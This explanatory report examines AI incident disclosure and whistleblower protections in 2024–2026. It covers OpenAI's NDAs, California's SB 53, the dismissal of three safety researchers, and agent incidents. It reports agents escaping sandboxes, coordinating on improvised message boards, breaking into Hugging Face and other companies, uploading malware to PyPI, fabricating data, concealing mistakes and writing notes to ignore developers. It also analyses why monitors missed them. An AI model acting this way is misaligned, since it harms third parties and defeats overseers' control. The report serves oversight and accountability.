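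In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up their right to a whistleblower's reward and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. If so, the contracts discouraged reports to the government as well as to the press. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms, but it did not directly address whether the older contracts had made the required exceptions for such disclosures.

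Employees can still face pressure to keep quiet after a company removes a clause from their contracts. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Kokotajlo describing a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for such AI, left two months later, partly because of limits on what he could publish. Brundage thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's rules, so he is a fairly credible witness that they had become tight.

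### The 2023 intrusion and the case for secrecy

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

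This was an ordinary security breach in which no AI system misbehaved, but the executives faced the same choice as a company that discovers an AI incident. They reportedly decided not to announce the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not consider it a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. American laws on data breaches mostly concern personal information, so OpenAI probably had no duty to disclose it. The decision still counts as concealment, although the executives' reasons may have been sincere.

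If most of OpenAI's few hundred employees at the time heard about the breach at the meeting, they kept it out of the press for about fifteen months. This makes it more plausible that an AI incident known to a much smaller team could stay private for a year. Most employees would consider a security breach confidential whatever they had signed, so this is not good evidence that the exit agreements caused the silence.

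The intrusion also illustrates why AI companies need secrets. A rival or foreign government that copied a training method could save years of work. Attackers might use a full account of how an agent got out of its sandbox to exploit the weakness before anyone has fixed it. Companies also hold customers' conversations, employees' personal data and other firms' information. These are strong arguments for nondisclosure agreements with a clear scope, but they do not justify a lifelong ban on criticism, because a person can call a company reckless without revealing any of this information.

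Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher at OpenAI who thought its security was too weak, sent the board a memo after the breach about the risk of theft by foreign governments. In April 2024 the company fired him and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document on safety and security that he had checked for sensitive details and shared with three outside researchers for feedback. These details come only from Aschenbrenner, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal. The disagreement over whether employees may show internal work to outside experts returned in 2026.

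### What the law and OpenAI's own policy protect

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to make contracts or rules that stop certain employees from reporting violations of the law, including of its requirement that developers report some incidents to the state. The same protection covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, a term that applies only to risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Developers also may not retaliate against these employees for either kind of report. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe that the violation or danger exists.

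If the company fires someone who made such a report, the employee can sue but has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, to a higher standard, that it would have fired the person anyway for a legitimate reason. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These protections would have been valuable in 2024, but they have large gaps. They cover only employees whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, the events the law requires developers to report. An engineer in another department who notices a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who can supervise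 the employee or deal with the problem, but not disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators.

Suppose an AI agent escapes its sandbox during a test and reaches an off-limits company server, but does no damage. A safety researcher thinks other developers should know, because their sandboxes may have the same flaw. If the company has broken no law and the event did not come close to catastrophe, SB 53 gives the researcher no clear right to tell even the attorney general, let alone a colleague at another company. The law therefore gives little protection to employees who disclose near misses, though their reports would be especially useful to other developers.

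OpenAI's own rules are broader in one respect, because its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, invites staff to raise any good-faith concern that the company's AI could harm customers, other people or society. The policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, and lets people report anonymously. It also says staff may go to regulators, police or Congress without informing OpenAI first. This is a great improvement on an agreement that nobody could mention. The researcher in the example could raise the near miss inside the company and claim the policy's protection.

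However, the policy treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. A report of misconduct can lead to an investigation with interviews and documents. When somebody escalates a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. According to the policy, this is not a formal investigation, and people may disagree in good faith about the outcome. The process is sensible for a debate over whether a model is ready for release, but less reassuring for an employee who suspects that the decision-makers already know about an incident and prefer to keep it quiet, though the team can take a concern to a board committee.

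The same policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and improper access to systems as examples of misconduct. It also says that the law may protect staff in the European Union who go to the press or to campaign groups, but only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report led to no appropriate action or when the public faces imminent danger. This protection resembles the fourth commitment in the right-to-warn letter and has no equivalent in SB 53.

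When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Publishing a policy, however, is little evidence of how a company applies it in practice.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to examine the incident. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang managed programmes on the safety team.

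OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). It said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct. On 9 October, after the researchers replied publicly, it called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Fortune there had been a number of violations, but did not connect them with METR or the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

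The researchers each gave a different account of the reasons for the decision. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He said he was told orally, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni added in their joint letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies for it "in real time", and that Korbak had made every effort to follow them as they stood.

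Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of misbehaviour. If one company gives up readable reasoning for better performance, its competitors have a reason to follow, so an agreement requires long discussions with people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, Balesni coordinated these discussions with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

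By Wang's account, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages then appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and asked again to have the access removed.

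The three also denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site. On 1 September, the site had reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that might make the model harder to monitor. The three said the article had damaged their own work. They had heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had had no chance to respond.

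These accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have fired Korbak over his communications with METR, as he says, because he sent something it had not authorised. The company could then truthfully say that it had punished him for breaking its information rules and had no objection to safety concerns. The dispute would be about what he sent and whether anyone had approved it. If OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation, an honest employee might easily have broken one, and dismissal would be a harsh penalty.

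In its October statements, OpenAI did not identify the information, the recipients or the rules involved. It also did not say whether anyone had warned the three researchers beforehand, or whether the disclosures harmed the company or anybody else. The researchers did not publish the messages and documents that would support their side. Both sides may have good reasons, since OpenAI has to respect its former employees' privacy and the disputed material may be confidential. But without these details, outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Wang's case sounds like a minor accident as she describes it, but OpenAI may know something that would change that impression.

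Whistleblower law might not settle the matter even if all the facts were known. The letter does not allege that OpenAI broke the law or that the three had reported a danger to the authorities. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to METR, although it could protect raising a catastrophic risk with a manager. A court would more likely have to decide what Korbak's job allowed him to tell METR.

Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. The argument is sound in one respect, whether or not the researchers were right. OpenAI made the accusation, investigated it, decided the penalty and holds most of the evidence, so even if it acted properly at every step, it can't easily show this to anyone else.

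### Whether colleagues will fall silent

The researchers worried most about the employees who remained. If conduct that was normal in September was grounds for dismissal in October, they wrote, everyone at OpenAI would be "left guessing where the line is". This uncertainty works in the same way as the exit agreements, though OpenAI may not have intended it. An employee who doesn't know exactly which documents METR may see, but knows that a colleague lost his job after dealing with METR, will probably share less than the rules allow, or ask a lawyer first and reply a week late. An outside investigator might then miss an important log even though nobody decided to hide it.

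Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's staff were not easily frightened before the dismissals. According to the letter, 394 of them had signed a public petition in the summer about slowing down AI development. The three also wrote that they could raise concerns and disagree openly until the week they were dismissed, and their praise is credible because the company had just fired them. METR published its detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, before the dismissals, so they cannot have suppressed it. Any effect would be on later incidents and would be very hard to measure, because frightened employees seldom say that they are frightened.

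The researchers could at least state their case within days, under their own names. In early 2024, a departing employee who did the same would have risked losing vested equity. The publicity after 2024 therefore seems to have made it easier for former employees to speak, but current employees have as much reason as ever to worry about their jobs.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect staff, and would also protect the company's secrets by making real violations easier to prove. They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, and on 16 November its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four outside assessors. The fear of restrictions has more support. Altman had promised outside evaluators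 the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive.

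## OpenAI's agent incidents of May to September 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, which it had discovered the day before. On 4 September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also left thousands of messages on an obscure German wiki in May and June. Somebody on OpenAI's network had looked at the wiki as early as 21 June, but the company acknowledged the episode only after the researchers and Reuters made it public. In both cases, models being tested internally had left the environment OpenAI intended for them.

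OpenAI handled both incidents in the same summer, but it disclosed the break-in within a day and apparently kept quiet about the wiki messages for weeks. OpenAI says the break-in was a security incident and the wiki was a research matter. Another difference is that Hugging Face had already publicly reported an intruder, while no outsider had publicly connected the wiki messages with OpenAI.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

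The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells, but an experimental model carried out most of the intrusion. Only a few employees used the experimental model, so no customer could have noticed beforehand that it misbehaved.

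According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, agents in earlier training runs began leaving one another messages on an internal server on 12 May. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not identify the team in the report or explain whom the team told.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity in the research network. Staff traced it to agents that were taking the ExploitGym test and using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, so it continued. They apparently did not realise that agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before.

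Late on 4 July, the server failed under the volume of the agents' activity. This time the responders found the administrator control. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. Rebuilding the server erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand what the agents' messages meant.

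One team at OpenAI knew in late May that the company's models were reaching the open internet, although The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* attributes that knowledge to the company. By 5 July, at least two groups of employees had seen the agents exchanging messages, but the people with the authority to halt everything had not heard about it or had not grasped why it mattered. CDC's leaders also learned late about the agency's influenza accident in 2014. Nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI hid the early warnings from superiors, so the most likely explanation is that nobody had a clear duty to pass them on.

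The decision of 27 June may have seemed reasonable at the time, though it looks bad in hindsight. A hacking test is meant to produce behaviour that sets off security alarms, so an engineer who traces an alarm to the test can easily conclude that nothing is wrong. A laboratory would have the same problem if it deliberately released a harmless test organism and then dismissed every positive air sample. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

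On the same day, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and in a shorter summary that they "should have". Only the summary's wording admits fault. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) mentions that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week, which would be a reason for caution. But since OpenAI published the stronger wording too, it probably wasn't determined to avoid any admission.

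### How OpenAI found out about the breach

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody at OpenAI noticed. The company had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

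Hugging Face detected the intruder, stopped it and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The company did not yet know which AI model was behind the attack, as the programmer Willison (2026) records. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. This is good evidence that the employees who made the enquiry did not know their own company was responsible. Up to that point, the breach is an example of the detection gap.

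On 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged activity in the company's own systems, and responders began to shut down the test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and they contacted Hugging Face again. During its own investigation, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of one of OpenAI's servers. These matches showed that the two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI published its statement the following day.

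OpenAI quickly and plainly said that its own models were responsible. But this is weak evidence of how the company behaves when nobody else knows about an incident, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and held a clue that pointed to OpenAI. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would probably have identified it anyway, and OpenAI would have looked much worse for its silence than for the breach.

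In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary and credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack. It also wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alarm on 19 July, but that alarm concerned a different target and came six days after the agents had finished at Hugging Face. The statement did not mention the sightings of late May or the alert of 27 June. OpenAI may not yet have connected them with the breach, since it had been investigating for only two days.

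On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, plus a few accounts in other tests. It wrote that it had found nothing else "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face breach. This was consistent with the wiki incident, in which no servers were taken over, but readers would not have guessed from it that the incident had happened.

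### What the August investigations covered

On 5 August, OpenAI employees told the Black Hat computer security conference that the agents' unauthorised activity had begun in May. Three weeks later, the company published its 37-page technical report, which described the late-May sighting and the decision of 27 June. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published their own 91-page investigation.

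Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators read raw records that outsiders almost never see. When they complained that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied more. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it values at roughly $400,000.

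OpenAI limited the researchers' study to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of its investigation. They could therefore establish a great deal about what the agents did, but very little about what OpenAI's employees knew. The late-May sighting happened before the study period. The alert of 27 June fell within it, but the researchers were studying the agents, not the people on call. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so OpenAI is the only source for most of what is publicly known about its missed warnings.

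METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and it acknowledges in its report that a harsh account might discourage other companies from giving outsiders access. These incentives influenced some of the investigators' choices about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR states that the company removed nothing important to the findings except where noted.

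*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI's report left out the instructions that researchers gave the agents, any computer code, and examples of the agents' messages. The instructions matter most, because they would show whether OpenAI had told the agents to stay within limits or had encouraged them to try anything. OpenAI did not answer Forlini's question about them. The complaint about the messages is only partly fair, since OpenAI quoted several in a summary published the same day. The company may have left out code to avoid helping attackers, although Hugging Face had included some in its own account.

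Forlini could not have noticed that the report also omitted the German wiki, because outsiders did not yet know there was anything to ask about it.

### The messages on the German wiki

On 24 May 2026, OpenAI's agents began posting on DSEWiki, a website that German-speaking software developers once wrote and edited together. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The agents had been given timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on DSEWiki and 18,000 in all, with the rest on sites such as Uncyclopedia, a parody encyclopedia.

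A moderator of the wiki noticed the flood of posts in June and began deleting them, and the agents responded by creating backup pages. Someone outside OpenAI had therefore detected the incident while it was still happening, but it would have been hard to tell from the posts that they came from an AI company's failed test. Some of the agents called themselves "OpenAIResearcher" or something similar, but anybody can choose such a name. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud computing service, which has many customers.

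Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former financial trader, found the posts in late August. They had been searching the web for signs of AI agents acting without permission, and nobody had tipped them off, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). With two colleagues, they rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published them on 4 September. As with the tissue that two pathologists kept in Sverdlovsk, the evidence survived because somebody other than the responsible institution had stored it. If the agents had chosen a site that permanently erases deleted pages, little might have been left to find.

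Once people knew what to look for, they quickly found more posts that appeared to be by OpenAI's agents. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that independent researchers had identified such posts on a dozen further websites, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers adding to the list the next day. The posts had been public all along, but outsiders had not found them because they had no reason to search. A short notice from OpenAI in June would have given them a reason.

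### Who knew about the wiki

The earliest evidence that OpenAI knew is in the wiki's records. On 21 June, addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began visiting the site, moving between pages as a person would. The posting stopped the next day. The obvious explanation is that an employee found the messages and somebody shut down the agents. But the agents' task may have been about to end anyway, or the visitor may have told nobody senior. The visits don't show who the person was or who else was told.

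Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter. According to Stan's summary of the report, OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and did not disclose it while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) adds that unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but this denial does not cover executives who are not lawyers.

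Anonymous sources can be mistaken or have a grudge, and an executive who tells staff not to discuss an open investigation may be doing nothing unusual. OpenAI could have cleared up much of this uncertainty by giving a date, but when it acknowledged the incident on 5 September, it did not say what it had known or when it had learned it.

Publication came 75 days after the first visits from OpenAI's network. Some of that delay may have been another failure to pass information upwards, like those of May and June. If the researcher who visited the wiki told only a few colleagues, and leaders heard about it in August, then for the first several weeks nobody had decided to keep it secret. But if Reuters' sources are right, officials knew for at least the last few weeks and chose not to publish. That would be concealment, even if their reasons seemed good to them.

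OpenAI had two clear opportunities to mention the wiki in that time. The first was the technical report of 26 August, in which OpenAI wrote that agents sometimes learned during training to communicate through improvised channels. It gave what it called a hypothetical example, in which an agent offers the answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. In the accompanying summary, it described the example as "highly representative of the behavior we saw". The example closely resembles what the agents did on DSEWiki, so OpenAI had in effect described the behaviour without revealing that it had happened on other people's websites.

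The same report gives 26 May, two days after the wiki posts began, as the date of the earliest confirmed file that agents wrote to an outside platform. OpenAI could reply that a wiki post is not a file and that the report was about Hugging Face. The second reply is less convincing because the report also included some activity from late May that, by OpenAI's own account, came from unrelated research and had no known connection with the breach. It is hard to see why the wiki was less relevant than that activity.

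OpenAI had a second opportunity to disclose the wiki when two Democratic representatives, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether it knew of any cases similar to the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that the company replied on 31 August but did not mention the wiki, although one question rather clearly asked about such incidents. Mowshowitz calls this a cover-up. Ryan's complaint, as Nolan reports it, was that OpenAI had refused to answer the questions.

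These accounts describe a refusal to answer, which is less serious than a false answer. But the question was specific, and people at OpenAI had very probably known the answer for ten weeks by then. A company under investigation by several attorneys general may have legal reasons to say little, but OpenAI could still have told the two representatives that there was another incident it was not ready to discuss.

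The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. If the report arrived before 31 August, OpenAI withheld from US legislators information it had already given a European regulator. If it arrived after 4 September, the authorities may have learned of the incident from the press.

Mowshowitz also accuses OpenAI of keeping the wiki out of METR's investigation, which covered events from 26 June, four days after the posting stopped. There is little evidence that OpenAI excluded it deliberately. Agents gained administrator control of OpenAI's internal server on 26 June, so that was a natural starting date for a study of the Hugging Face breach. Either way, the only outsiders with access to OpenAI's internal records had no mandate to look at the wiki.

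### A research question or a security incident

OpenAI explained its silence in a post on X on 5 September. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," it wrote. It had therefore reported such findings in research publications. It handled the Hugging Face breach through its usual process for security incidents, and disclosed it, because the breach had harmed the security of two companies. OpenAI saw the wiki as another example of behaviour it had already described in its research on coding agents and its safety notes for GPT-5.6. It accepted that the distinction between research findings and security incidents was becoming harder to maintain, because misalignment had begun to affect the real world in new ways.

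This explanation has some merit. Models cheat on tests very often in training, and a company that announced every case would bury the important ones. Similarly, microbiologists don't announce every contaminated dish, but may later publish how often dishes get contaminated. The direct harm on DSEWiki was also small. The agents defaced a website that hardly anybody used and wasted a moderator's time. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*, OpenAI disputed that the activity amounted to hacking.

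Unlike the microbiologist, who owns the contaminated dish, OpenAI did not own DSEWiki. The wiki's moderator spent part of June fighting thousands of posts without being told where they came from. When an agent acts on somebody else's property, the owner has an interest in knowing, whether or not the developer finds the incident scientifically interesting. OpenAI acknowledged this in September, when it said it was still notifying others whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

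The explanation also fits June much better than August. In June, an employee could honestly have regarded the wiki as a curious result of training, to be studied and fixed. By late July, agents that shared information through a message board had broken into another company, which OpenAI called an unprecedented incident. After that, the wiki was obviously a forerunner. OpenAI searched its training records in detail for the origins of the agents' behaviour and published its findings, but left out the wiki, an actual case on public websites. That omission is hard to explain as a habit of treating misalignment as research.

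An organisation can keep an incident from the public without anyone lying. Suppose an engineer finds a company's agents posting on a stranger's website and sends the logs to the team that studies model behaviour. The researchers work out why it happened and change the training. Nobody tells the security team, whose procedures include notifying outsiders, or the lawyers, who would check whether the company has to report it. Six months later, a paper mentions that agents "in rare cases" communicate without permission. Readers learn that such incidents happen, but not who was affected by this one or when. Stan similarly criticises OpenAI for publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances.

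OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists external reporting among its steps for handling critical safety incidents. The company had no standard for less serious incidents, and Gizmodo quotes its admission that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing them. How OpenAI classified an event therefore largely determined whether anyone outside the company would hear of it. As at the University of Wisconsin in 2019, the institution that a report might harm also decided whether the event required one.

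Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face breach would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. Publication alone would not have stopped the ExploitGym test. But when the alert came on 27 June, five days after posting on the wiki ended, the on-call staff had to judge whether agents with a message board were dangerous. They would have had a much better reason to stop the test if they had known that other agents with a message board had just spent a month on outside websites. Von Arx's view is plausible but uncertain, because the staff let the run continue even after seeing the internal board themselves. The benefit would also have come mainly from telling colleagues, which OpenAI could have done without telling the public.

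### Six more incidents and a disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and announced a procedure for reporting others. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them. In the earliest, in October 2025, a model uploaded material to a public file-sharing site without asking the user. This happened again in January. In another case, agents working together put a spreadsheet online despite instructions to use only local files. One model looked for other people's access keys, failed to get the financial data it needed, and made up the figures.

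Two of the incidents involved deception. While OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data. An unreleased model related to Astra, OpenAI's next major model, wrote notes to itself that included directions to ignore its developers, and OpenAI found 27 such notes. In the remaining incident, which OpenAI had already described in August, an internal server was used as a message board.

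OpenAI disclosed the first upload almost eleven months after it happened, but it may not have known about the upload for all of that time. Fried and Sabin do not report when employees first noticed each incident. The company had been searching millions of old records since the Hugging Face breach, and may have found the October upload only during that search. In that case, most of the delay came from failing to detect the upload. If an employee had seen it at the time and filed it as a research finding, the delay would be part of the reporting gap. Readers could tell which of these happened if the disclosure gave the date of discovery as well as the date of the event.

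Most of these incidents were less dramatic than the break-in, and under its earlier practice OpenAI would probably have mentioned them only as general patterns, if at all. Publishing them was a real change, but OpenAI made it under pressure, twelve days after outsiders had exposed the wiki. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide standard existed, and hoped the framework would help shape one.

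Under the framework, any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment. The safety and alignment teams review it and decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones that involve other organisations, take longer. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but security or legal obligations can delay the details.

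These targets would have made a large difference if they had applied to the wiki incident. If an employee had flagged the posts on Monday 22 June, the day the posts stopped, six business days would have ended on 30 June and 12 on about 9 July, two days before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. But reviewers could reasonably have sent the case to the slowest track, because the wiki belonged to somebody else and the agents had also written to several other sites. The framework is therefore stricter about incidents that stay inside OpenAI than about those in which outsiders have the greatest stake.

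Some of that flexibility is justified, for example to give another company time to fix a flaw that the agents have found. But even a complicated incident can be announced quickly. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI published a first account within a day and a full one five weeks later. An initial notice about the wiki could have been just as brief.

Everyone who makes decisions under the framework works for OpenAI. An employee who thinks the reviewers have wrongly kept an incident private can appeal to senior leadership, but according to Reuters' sources, people in senior positions had kept the wiki quiet. The employee would also have to be willing to challenge the reviewers' decision, and the dismissal of the three safety researchers about two weeks later gave staff a new reason to be cautious.

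To check whether OpenAI's later disclosures met the targets, an outsider would need to know when an employee flagged each incident, which track the reviewers chose, and when they chose it. Fried and Sabin do not say whether the six or 12 days begin with the flag or with the reviewers' decision. If they begin with the decision, OpenAI could review a case for months and still meet the target. OpenAI could remove this doubt by including these dates in every disclosure and publishing how many flagged cases it had decided not to disclose.

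## Anthropic's searches of its own records in 2026

Two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Within a week it found and disclosed three in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. A fourth became known in August, and in October Anthropic reported a group of milder incidents, including a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. The oldest of the four break-ins dated from January, and Anthropic had records of all four that apparently nobody had read.

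### The July review

When a model takes a test, software saves a transcript of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and their output. On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began searching transcripts of cybersecurity tests for signs that Claude had reached the internet from environments that should have been sealed. It found worrying examples that day and halted all such tests. By Friday it had identified three incidents. On Monday it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests, and on Thursday 30 July it told the public. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review covered 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins.

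All three incidents began with exercises in which Claude had to break into a simulated network and find a piece of secret data. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the machines online.

In four of the six runs, the model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. Fifteen real systems installed it, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company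 was real.

Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three affected organisations had noticed the break-ins before Anthropic told them. At that point Anthropic could be sure of this for only two of them, because it had not yet managed to reach the third.

### Why nobody had noticed

PyPI's security system detected the malicious software and removed it after about an hour, but nobody learned from the removal that the uploader was an AI model taking a test. The moderator of the German wiki had been in much the same position in June.

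Anthropic and Irregular were better placed to detect the incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that they could have checked that the machines were offline, watched the tests as they ran, or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm. Each company may have assumed that the other had checked the connection.

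On 31 August Anthropic explained why its own monitoring had failed. In the spring it had worked hard on security and on monitoring its employees' coding agents, but according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The company watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

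Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a company reads a random 1% of 141,006 transcripts, it has about a 6% chance of picking at least one of the six that mattered. If it reads 10%, it will still miss all six slightly more than half the time. A sample can show that a problem is common, but a single break-in can do serious damage, so a developer has to read nearly every transcript or have software do so.

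Six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, isn't the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance, because many of the runs may have had no working internet connection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tests differed in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that Anthropic's low figure may be due more to a lack of internet access than to the models' restraint.

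### A fourth incident and 481 million transcripts

Anthropic wanted to publish quickly in July, so it had an AI agent do much of the searching. The agent missed a set of tests that had also been connected to the internet. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate the incidents independently. They included a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, from about seven months earlier. Anthropic found this incident itself, but might have found it later if it had not been preparing its records for an outside reader.

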